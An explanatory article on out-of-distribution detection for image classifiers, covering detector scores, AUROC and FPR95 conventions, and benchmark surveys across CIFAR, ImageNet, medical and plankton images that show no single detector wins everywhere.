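# Why no single out-of-distribution detector wins everywhere, and the case for combining several

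## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a rule that flags inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Engineers add one because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, even when none of them fits. For example, a network built to sort pictures into ten kinds of object will put an X-ray into one of the ten. The flag lets the system withhold the answer or hand the case to a person. Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors since 2016, mostly for image classifiers. None performs best on every dataset, so some researchers now run several together.

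*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a network that classifies CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The network received one image from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits, for which it has no class. Its top class had a probability of 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the digit, so that probability barely distinguishes the two. The energy, a second number computed from the same network (formula below), was −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and −7.11 for the digit. A detector that flags any image with an energy above −9 would therefore flag only the digit.

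Every detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$ for how unusual it is and flags $x$ when $s(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the threshold. Data from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all other data are out-of-distribution (OOD). Nobody knows beforehand which OOD inputs will turn up, so engineers usually set $\lambda$ on ID data alone, for instance so that 95% of held-out ID images score below it. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Much of the research concerns *post-hoc* detectors, which work on a trained network without changing its weights.

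### New classes, and familiar classes that look different

When a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a picture of an apple or a mountain, which belongs to none of its ten classes, researchers call this a semantic shift. A blurred photograph of a dog is a covariate shift, because the class is familiar and only the appearance has changed. Most benchmarks count only new classes as OOD and treat the blurred dog as in-distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) defend this choice in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a public benchmark that covers about 40 methods. They argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. They add that systems usually discard the classifier's answer on flagged inputs, so flagging the blurry dog throws away an answer that may well be right.

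The line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is less obvious than a definition by class suggests. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists sensor corruptions alongside new object categories among the inputs that a deployed model should detect, although its experiments also define OOD by class. Whether flagging a badly corrupted photograph is a mistake surely depends on whether the classifier still gets such photographs right. Benchmark designers have to decide by convention whether to count it as one.

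### AUROC and FPR95

The detection rate alone is not enough to judge a detector, because one with a very low threshold flags everything and so catches every out-of-distribution input. Researchers usually use the AUROC instead, which is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. As Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the area is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

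It is easy to compute by hand. Suppose four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four OOD images score 3.5, 5, 6 and 7. That makes sixteen pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The OOD images at 5, 6 and 7 outscore all four ID images, which gives twelve correct pairs, and the one at 3.5 outscores three of the four. Fifteen of sixteen pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 93.75%. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

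AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing every score would not change it. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC even when the network is confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and the network gave its top class an average probability of 91%. A detector based on that probability still had an AUROC of 90%, because real digits mostly received an even higher probability.

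AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate raises about fifty false alarms for each OOD input, even if its AUROC is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on how common in-distribution and OOD inputs are. AUROC also covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use.

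FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, the one that gives a 95% true positive rate. Papers disagree about whether "positive" means in-distribution or out-of-distribution, so the name FPR95 can refer to two different quantities. The same quantity can also appear under two names. For example, *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reports as FNR@95 what it notes other authors call FPR@95.

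| Source | Positive group | Name of the measure | Where the threshold sits | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ID | FPR95 | 95% of ID images pass | OOD images that also pass |
| Zhang and colleagues | OOD | FPR@95 | the detector flags 95% of OOD images | ID images that it also flags |
| Tajwar and colleagues | ID | FNR@95 | the detector flags 95% of OOD images | ID images that it also flags |

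The choice of positive group can change the measured error even when the detector and the data stay the same. Suppose the 3.5 in the earlier set of eight scores is lowered to 2.5, and the threshold must catch all four positive images, since 95% of four is not a whole number. A threshold that catches every OOD image must sit at 2.5 or below, so it also flags the ID images at 3 and 4, an error of 50%. A threshold that passes every ID image must sit above 4, and it misses only the OOD image at 2.5, an error of 25%. Swapping the positive group and reversing the sign of the scores does not change AUROC, because $P(S > E) = P(-E > -S)$, where $S$ and $E$ are scores from the two groups.

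From here on, a higher score means a more unusual input, and OOD inputs are the positives. Several formulas below therefore have the opposite sign from those in the original papers. Each FPR95 figure is labeled with the group, in-distribution or OOD, that the threshold is set to classify correctly 95% of the time.

The false positive rate and AUROC can disagree about which detector is better. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, with SVHN as the OOD data and 95% of CIFAR-10 images passing, a detector based on the top probability also passed 48.49% of the SVHN digits, while one based on energy passed 35.59%. The energy detector is clearly better by this measure but slightly worse by AUROC, with 90.96% against 91.89%.

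### Scores from the network's output

When a classifier processes an image, its second-to-last layer produces a feature vector $h(x)$, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a network many of these papers use. The last layer turns the features into one raw number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k(x) = e^{f_k(x)} / \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. Krumpl and colleagues sort 21 post-hoc detectors by the quantities they use. Seven use only the output, four use the feature vector, seven use both, two use layers deeper inside the network and one uses gradients.

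The starting point for all of them is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, which appeared at a conference in 2017. Its score is the maximum softmax probability with the sign reversed:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

The intuition is that a network tends to be less confident in any one class when the input is strange. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the baseline paper with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the method as still not trivial to beat.

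Its weakness is that softmax keeps only the differences between logits. In a network with three classes, the logits 12, 2, 2 and the logits 6, −4, −4 give identical probabilities, with the top one at about 0.9999, although the largest logit is twice as big in the first case. The energy score of Liu and colleagues keeps that information:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The energy is about −12 in the first case and −6 in the second, so the second input counts as more unusual. Liu and colleagues also show that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals $E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$. For ID inputs, the energy tends to be low and the top logit high, so the two terms partly cancel.

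A still simpler fix is to use the top logit, $s(x) = -\max_k f_k(x)$. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Such a classifier may split the probability for an ordinary photograph among several similar classes, which leaves the maximum probability low. Logits do not have to add up to one, so a high logit for one class does not force down the logits of similar classes. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are easy to tell apart, the change raised average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 categories, as the ID data, average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%.

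When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is nearly equal to the negative of that logit, so these last two detectors are closely related. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues' AUROCs for the two differ by less than 0.6 percentage points. A fourth output-based detector, ODIN, still uses softmax, but it first adds a small calculated perturbation to the image and then divides the logits by a constant called the temperature.

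### Distances between features

A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and an input can lie a long way from every boundary without lying near any training example. Such an input gets a confident answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore proposed to measure where the input falls in feature space. They compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class from the training data, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that describes how the features spread around those means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

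$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the features vary less.

In one of their tests, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, the threshold was set so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images passed. The softmax baseline then caught 32.47% of SVHN digits, and the distance score caught 54.51%. Their full method, which perturbs the image and adds up distances from many layers, caught 96.42%. That last figure needs some care because the full method uses validation samples to weight the layers, and Tajwar and colleagues point out that this tuning uses OOD samples. In their own experiments, Tajwar and colleagues use only the final feature layer.

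Lee and colleagues justify the score by showing that if the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with the same covariance for every class, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, because a softmax classifier can work well on features that are far from Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a normality test on the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption at the 5% level.

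Their alternative assumes no particular shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest training example:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $z$ among the training features, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the nearest prevents a single stray training image from making every input near it look ID. On the same CIFAR-10 network, with 95% of ID images passing, this detector wrongly accepted an average of 29.15% of OOD images, compared with 37.94% for the Mahalanobis detector. The drawback is that it has to store the training features and search them for each new input.

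### Reshaped activations, residuals and inner layers

A further group of detectors alters the feature vector and then applies an ordinary output score. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, looked at the individual entries of that vector, the activations, in a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. On ID images the average activation was nearly level from one entry to the next. On OOD images it was jagged, and a few entries shot far above the rest. Such spikes feed into the logits and make the network overconfident. ReAct cuts them off at a ceiling $c$:

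$$\bar h_i(x) = \min(h_i(x),\, c)$$

The last layer then computes logits from the clipped features, and the energy of those logits is the score. With $c$ at the 90th percentile of ID activations and the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, clipping reduced the share of images wrongly accepted as ID from 55.72% to 20.38% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Setting $c$ too low can make detection worse than not clipping at all. On average over four OOD datasets, the share wrongly accepted was 58.41% without clipping, 31.43% with $c$ at the 90th percentile, and 74.62% with $c$ at the 65th, where clipping also damages the activations of ID images.

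*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASH, which instead sets to zero all of an input's activations below their $p$-th percentile. One variant, ASH-S, then multiplies the remaining activations by $\exp(s_1/s_2)$, where $s_1$ is the sum of the activations before pruning and $s_2$ is the sum after it. The result goes to the last layer, and the energy score is again used to flag OOD inputs. On ImageNet, ASH-S works best when it removes 90% of the activations. On the same four OOD datasets, and with the same 95% of ID images passing, it let through 22.80% of OOD images.

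Pruning without rescaling reduced the figure only to 50.32%, so most of the gain seems to come from the rescaling. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) analyses ASH's pruning and scaling separately, assuming that activations follow a Gaussian with the negative part cut off at zero. The resulting detector, SCALE, also reshapes the activations before scoring.

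ReAct trims the largest activations, while ASH keeps only the largest and enlarges them, yet both beat the plain energy score on the same ImageNet test. This is a reason for some caution about either paper's explanation of why its method works.

ViM also uses both features and logits, but without clipping. It measures the residual, roughly the part of an input's feature vector that the training features do not account for, and combines the size of that residual with the logits. An input with a large residual can therefore look suspicious even if its logits look normal.

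Gram uses the layers further inside the network. Each has many channels, and those in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels is active together, and the detector looks for abnormal values in these matrices. This may reveal an odd mixture of textures even when the final features look ordinary. GradNorm is the only gradient-based detector among Krumpl and colleagues' 21. It measures how far the softmax output is from uniform and takes the gradient of that distance with respect to the last layer's weights.

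### How a benchmark is laid out

A benchmark consists of one ID dataset, a classifier trained on it, and several OOD datasets whose classes do not overlap with the ID ones. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for CIFAR-10, the classifier is trained on 50,000 images, and 9,000 test images serve as the ID examples. Two of the six OOD datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, show everyday objects much as CIFAR-10 does and form the *near-OOD* group. The other four form the *far-OOD* group and contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), close-ups of textures, and photographs of places. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the places dataset because they showed things that CIFAR also contains. They also left out resized versions of two older datasets because the resizing had left marks that revealed the images as OOD.

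Testing a detector on one OOD dataset is not enough, because its score can vary widely from one dataset to another. In the CIFAR-10 results of Sun, Ming and colleagues, with the threshold set to pass 95% of ID images, the Mahalanobis detector let through 6.02% of the images in iSUN but 83.50% of those in Places365, even though both datasets are collections of scenes.

For each OOD dataset, the benchmark computes an AUROC against the same ID test images, then averages the scores within the near and far groups. Zhang and colleagues tune detectors with adjustable settings on a separate validation set, whose OOD classes do not appear in the test set, because earlier papers had often tuned on the test data. On the CIFAR benchmarks, they also train each network three times to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

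The labels "near" and "far" don't mean the same thing on every benchmark. For CIFAR-10, they describe the content of the images. ImageNet-1K has a thousand very varied classes, so it is hard to say what would be semantically close to them, and Zhang and colleagues instead grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. They put SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images, in the near group because detectors struggled with them. Near-OOD is therefore harder than far-OOD on ImageNet partly by construction. When the groups are based on content, near-OOD is not always harder. On CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline gets an AUROC of 80.27% on the near group and 77.76% on the far one. Krumpl and colleagues add two groups to the ImageNet layout, an extreme group of MNIST digits and small grey pictures of clothing, and a synthetic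 group of artificial images that test for particular weaknesses such as sensor failure.

Evaluators also choose which images count as ID. In their "full-spectrum" setting, Zhang and colleagues add altered images of known classes, such as corrupted photographs and artistic renderings, to the ImageNet test set, and count it as a false alarm when a detector flags one. The near-OOD AUROC of the softmax baseline then falls from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors also lose more than 10%. Much of what these detectors pick up is therefore a change in how an image looks, whether or not its class is new.

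## Benchmark comparisons and which detector wins where

Most papers that introduce a detector show it beating older ones on datasets its inventors picked. Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *OpenOOD*, the 2022 forerunner of OpenOOD v1.5, complain that some papers report only the datasets on which their method does well. A survey that runs many detectors under the same rules is a better guide. Several groups have published such surveys since 2021, and no detector wins every test in any of them. The winner's margin varies a great deal.

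### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Tajwar and colleagues published an early survey of this kind in 2021. They trained a ResNet-34, a mid-sized image network, on each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and tested it on seven OOD datasets. Excluding those with overlapping classes left 16 ID-OOD pairs. They compared the softmax baseline, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector with their own new detector, POD. For each class, POD averages the squared distances from an input to stored training images, then uses the smallest average as its score. None of the four detectors had access to OOD images before the test. They then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training images.

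The table counts the pairs, out of 16, on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

| Comparison | All training images | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats the softmax baseline | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats the softmax baseline | 14 | 7 |
| POD beats the softmax baseline | 13 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis beats POD | 12 | 6 |
| POD beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |

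No detector beat another on all 16 pairs, but with all the training images Mahalanobis is a fairly clear favorite, beating each rival on at least 12. With a tenth of the images, the favorite is ODIN, which beats each rival on 13. Tajwar and colleagues attribute Mahalanobis's decline to its covariance matrix, which has an entry for every pair of features and so takes many images to estimate well. POD doesn't use this matrix, and with little data it beats Mahalanobis on 10 pairs.

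In these counts, a win by a tenth of a point has the same weight as a win by thirty points. A record of 12 to 4 is also less decisive than it looks, because 16 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. The swing from 12 wins to 3 is much harder to attribute to chance.

A single detector can win every comparison when the problem is narrower. When Tajwar and colleagues tuned the settings of ODIN and Mahalanobis on OOD images, ODIN beat both the softmax baseline and POD on all 16 pairs in the low-data experiment. They conclude that OOD detection as usually posed is too broad, and that researchers should look for more specific settings in which one method wins consistently.

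### OpenOOD

The first version of OpenOOD brought together 35 methods and nine benchmarks, some of them from related fields such as industrial defect detection. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods on four benchmarks, whose in-distribution datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K) and ImageNet-1K. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of the three smaller datasets and used a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

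Two of the detectors in the table below are new here. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, as ODIN does, but leaves the image alone. Relative Mahalanobis starts from the Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, whatever their class:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = s_{\text{Maha}}(x) - (h(x)-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_0)$$

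Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all the training features. The subtraction removes whatever makes an input unusual for every class and leaves what makes it a poor match for its closest class. The figures are AUROCs in percent. The bold figures are the highest in each column, and also the highest among all the post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested on these three datasets.

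| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.1 | 91.0 | **83.7** | 90.8 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 82.6 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
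| k nearest neighbors | **90.6** | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | **93.5** | 78.7 | 91.3 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 | 57.6 | 72.8 | 84.3 | 73.0 | 90.3 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 81.9 | 92.3 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | **93.9** | **78.2** | **95.7** |

Four detectors lead at least one of the six columns. The figures are best compared within a column, since the test images differ between benchmarks. The nearest-neighbor detector drops from 90.6% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD to 71.1% on ImageNet-1K near-OOD, while the softmax baseline drops from 88.0% to 76.0%. The nearest-neighbor detector therefore goes from 2.6 points ahead of the baseline to 4.9 behind. ASH goes from 12.8 points behind the baseline to 2.2 ahead. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 near-OOD had a standard deviation of only about one point over three training runs, so its poor result there isn't due to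 one bad run.

Methods that change the training show a similar pattern. RotPred adds the task of recognizing how far an image is rotated, and LogitNorm fixes the overall size of the logits during training. RotPred reached 92.68% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD and LogitNorm reached 96.74% on CIFAR-10 far-OOD, both better than any post-hoc detector. But on ImageNet-1K near-OOD, LogitNorm scored 74.62%, below the softmax baseline on a network trained normally.

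Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier with example OOD images, had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, at 88.30%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the example images resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, and this resemblance probably explains the win. On the far-OOD group, Outlier Exposure scored 81.41%, below relative Mahalanobis, which needs no example OOD images.

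They also suggest that no detector wins everywhere partly because researchers evaluate their methods so inconsistently. They charted the datasets in more than 100 papers and found no common pattern. If the inventors of a detector keep refining it on a favorite benchmark, it will tend to win there, however well it does elsewhere. ASH and ReAct both do best on ImageNet, where their inventors reported some of their main results. Researchers can now submit new methods to a public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), which at least holds the test data fixed.

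### Transformers and models trained on web-scale data

ResNets are convolutional networks, which process an image by combining small neighboring regions. Zhang and colleagues also tested two transformers, ViT and Swin, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while Relative Mahalanobis did much better. The transformers classify ImageNet more accurately (81.14% for ViT and 81.59% for Swin, against 76.18% for ResNet-50) but had no clear advantage in OOD detection.

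Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc detectors suit convolutional networks because their inventors designed them for such networks. ASH, for example, uses a scaling factor that divides one sum of activations by another, which makes sense if no activation is negative. ResNet features meet this condition, but ViT features can be negative.

Zhang and colleagues also compared an ordinary ViT classifier with two models trained on far more data. CLIP learned from images and their captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and they trained a single linear layer on top of its features. DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier on both near- and far-OOD images. CLIP clearly beat it on far-OOD images but had mixed results on near-OOD ones. This comparison covered only the softmax baseline and the top-logit detector,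 since most of the others do not work with CLIP, so it is better evidence about networks than about detectors.

### Medical images

Detector rankings change most when the images are medical. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tests 24 post-hoc detectors on three classifiers. The first sorts cells in stained tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else. The second identifies the surgical instrument in frames from gallbladder operations. The third distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people with normal cognition. The near-OOD images include cells from other kinds of tumor, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumors.

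Averaged over the three near-OOD groups, Mahalanobis has an AUROC of 78.61% and ASH 57.57%. On ImageNet-1K near-OOD, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with 55.44% for Mahalanobis and 78.17% for ASH. The gap is more than 20 points in both cases.

Detectors that use only the classifier's output generally did badly, and the energy score had an average AUROC of 48.81%, slightly worse than guessing. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tends to rate OOD images as more normal than ID ones. Gutbrod and colleagues traced one case of this in the surgical benchmark. When the classifier labeled an ID frame "grasper", its average probability was 79.07%. When it gave the same label to robotic instruments from operations on pigs, which were not in its training data, the average was 94.04%. Any detector that treats confidence as a sign of familiarity will rate these images as more familiar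 than the ID frames. On the brain scans, detectors that use only features average 92.08%, against 52.13% for those that use only the output, according to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*.

Gutbrod and colleagues offer a possible reason, which they leave for others to test. Medical images vary less in brightness than ordinary photographs, and medical classifiers usually have few classes, so the training features may form tighter clusters. This would make distances between features more informative.

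The version of Mahalanobis that sums distances from many layers has the highest average in the survey, 96.14%, but gets only 49.67% on ImageNet-1K near-OOD. The evidence for this reversal, which would be the largest of all, is weak, and Gutbrod and colleagues themselves mark the result as potentially misleading. They found that the detector succeeds largely because of changes in how the images look, such as those caused by a different scanner. It separated ID and OOD cells almost perfectly when the OOD cells came from another species, scanner and institution, but did much worse when only the tumor type changed. Its layer weights also depend on OOD validation images, which here came from the same datasets as the near-OOD test images.

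The surgical classifier alone gives a cleaner reversal. ViM beat ODIN on its near-OOD images, with an AUROC of 81.14% to ODIN's 41.78%, but lost on its far-OOD images of bowel polyps and eye surgery, 55.34% to 71.82%. The network and the ID test images are the same in both cases, so the kind of OOD image must explain the reversal. The exact figures are less reliable, because all 427 ID test frames come from a video of a single operation, and the classifier was trained on four others. If that operation happened to look unusual, every AUROC in the benchmark would be lower.

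### Plankton

Biologists who monitor the sea with underwater cameras need to separate the species they track from other creatures, bubbles and debris. Han, He and colleagues (2025) tested 22 detectors on this problem in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*. They split 92 image categories from Daya Bay in China into 54 ID categories, 26 near-OOD categories of other plankton, and 12 far-OOD categories such as bubbles and body fragments. They also used seven standard datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, as a general far-OOD group.

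On this benchmark, ViM has the highest AUROC on the near group (96.26%) and on bubbles and particles (97.57%), and its 99.97% on the general group is just below Mahalanobis at 99.98%. ASH, the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet-1K, gets 74.20% on the general group, well below the softmax baseline's 87.58%.

ViM's lead on the near-OOD group depends on the metric. When the threshold is set to pass 95% of ID images, ViM also passes 23.08% of near-OOD images and the energy detector passes 23.63%. When it is set to pass 99% of ID images, the energy detector does better, passing 57.49% to ViM's 64.25%. A biologist who must avoid losing rare specimens might prefer the energy detector despite its lower AUROC.

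Han and colleagues trained nine kinds of network and reported each detector on whichever network gave it the best test result. On the far-OOD groups, they reported Mahalanobis with DenseNet-169, the nearest-neighbor detector with ResNet-152, and energy with a ViT. Someone who already has a trained network cannot switch to another for each detector, so these rankings may not hold for their network. Picking the best of nine results also favors detectors whose results vary widely between networks.

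### A detector that nearly wins on every network

The best evidence for a single good detector probably comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026). Its OOD images come from the ImageNet-1K validation set, which normally supplies the ID test images. An earlier relabeling project had failed to match 2,597 of the 50,000 images to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each of these, and a third helped settle disagreements. They kept 655 images that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, but is labeled "electric ray". These images went through the same collection process as the ID images, so differences in style or resolution help a detector less.

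Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks, from a ResNet-50 to DINOv3, the 6.7-billion-parameter successor to DINOv2. Relative Mahalanobis++, which scales each feature vector to length one before computing the relative Mahalanobis score, does well on all eight. With the threshold set to pass 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images it passes is always the lowest or within 2.3 points of the lowest, and its AUROC is always within 2.1 points of the best. In a wider test with 30 networks, some version of Mahalanobis was best on 24.

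A detector's formula matters a great deal, even when the features are the same. On DINOv3 features, plain Mahalanobis accepts 93.0% of the OOD images as in-distribution, while relative Mahalanobis++ accepts 64.4%. The detector called "Mahalanobis" in one survey can therefore be much weaker than a later variant tested in another.

Being within 2.3 points may not be very impressive when measured by the share of OOD images passed, because the test is so hard that every detector passes most of them. On EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, thirteen of the 21 detectors pass between 65.0% and 68.2%, a spread little larger than the sampling error for 655 images. AUROC separates the detectors better. On that network, Energy passes only 2.2 points more OOD images than relative Mahalanobis++, but its AUROC is 68.9%, compared with 84.2% for relative Mahalanobis++.

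This result comes from changing the network while keeping the OOD images fixed. Rozumnyi and colleagues also kept one network, EVA02-L, and changed the test set, and the best detector varied again. Across 11 older OOD datasets, Mahalanobis++ accepted the smallest share of OOD images as in-distribution on four, ViM on two, and five other detectors on one each.

Some of that variety may come from errors in the datasets. The older datasets contain some images that show ImageNet classes, and a detector is marked down for correctly accepting them. The NINCO team took 400 images from each of the 11 datasets and removed those that show an ImageNet class. On the cleaned samples, the share of OOD images that the best detector wrongly accepted fell for all 11 datasets, from 22.6% to 12.2% on average. For Species, a dataset of plants and animals, it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%. Cleaning also changed which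 detector was best on seven of the 11 datasets.

Cleaning does not explain all seven of those changes. The cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images, so one image can move a result by more than half a point. When Rozumnyi and colleagues drew random samples of 655 images from full datasets, the overall ranking of the detectors barely changed, but they warn that samples this small may not reliably separate the top few. Even after cleaning, no detector wins everywhere, and six share the 11 first places.

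### Detectors that use a list of other names

Models such as CLIP allow a further kind of detector, and here it is easier to see why the winner changes. NegLabel compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a second list of names for things outside them. It scores the image by the share of its total similarity that falls on the known names:

$$s_{\text{neg}}(x) = -\frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}$$

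Here $t_c$ are the known class names, $\hat t_m$ are the other names, and $a(x,t)$ is an exponential function of the similarity between the image and the name. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several versions of the list of other names on eight models of this kind. One version contained 5,000 names from the dictionary WordNet, favoring those least like any known class. For another, they asked the language model GPT-5.4 for 20 close lookalikes of each class.

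With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) images, the detector accepted 1.2% of the images in a collection of plants when it used the WordNet list and 40.4% when it used the list of lookalikes. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, it accepted 74.6% with the WordNet list and 58.6% with the lookalikes. The formula and models were the same, and only the lists differed. To catch an out-of-distribution image, a list has to contain something close to it, and the two lists cover different kinds of images.

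Joining the lists is a simple way to combine detectors and works moderately well. Over 13 datasets other than Fi-ImageNet-1k, the joint list let through 46.8% of out-of-distribution inputs on average, against 47.2% for WordNet alone and 58.3% for the lookalikes alone. It was the best of the three on eight of those datasets. But on the plants it let through 5.2%, four times as many as WordNet alone.

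### Large reversals and small gaps

In the OpenOOD table, ReAct leads none of the six columns, but it is never more than 3.6 points behind the best post-hoc detector. The nearest-neighbor detector falls as much as 7.1 points behind, and ASH as much as 15.4. An engineer who had to choose one detector for all six columns would do best with ReAct if the aim were to avoid a bad result.

However, a gap of a few AUROC points can mean a large difference in errors. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, ReAct misorders 12.9% of ID-OOD pairs and the nearest-neighbor detector misorders 9.4%, so ReAct makes over a third more ordering mistakes. On the plankton benchmark, ViM's AUROC for bubbles and particles is only four points above the softmax baseline's. But when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, ViM accepts 13.82% of the bubbles and particles, while the baseline accepts 37.32%.

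ReAct, too, is consistent only on ordinary photographs with ResNets. It does much worse with transformers, and it averages 58.67% on the medical near-OOD groups, about 20 points below Mahalanobis. ViM is strong on the medical and plankton images but 6.1 points behind ASH on ImageNet-1K near-OOD. Relative Mahalanobis++ may do better, but neither Gutbrod and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested it. The older relative Mahalanobis averages 63.88% on the medical near-OOD groups, 17 points below ViM.

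On ordinary photographs and with similar networks, the leading detectors are often within a few points of each other, so using one sensible choice throughout loses little performance. Switching to medical images or a different kind of network, however, can turn one of the best detectors into one of the worst. All these surveys use images, so their rankings may not carry over to text or sound.

### Several causes change at once

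OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K benchmarks differ in dataset size, number of classes, image size, OOD test sets, network and training. Any of these differences might explain why ASH does better on ImageNet-1K and nearest neighbors do better on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. On near-OOD images, ASH trails the nearest-neighbor detector by 15.4 points on CIFAR-10 but leads it by 0.8 on ImageNet-200. A larger network therefore cannot explain this reversal. On ImageNet-1K, with the same OOD datasets as ImageNet-200, ASH's lead grows to 7.1 points. ImageNet-1K involves both a larger network and 800 more classes, so the table cannot separate the two effects.

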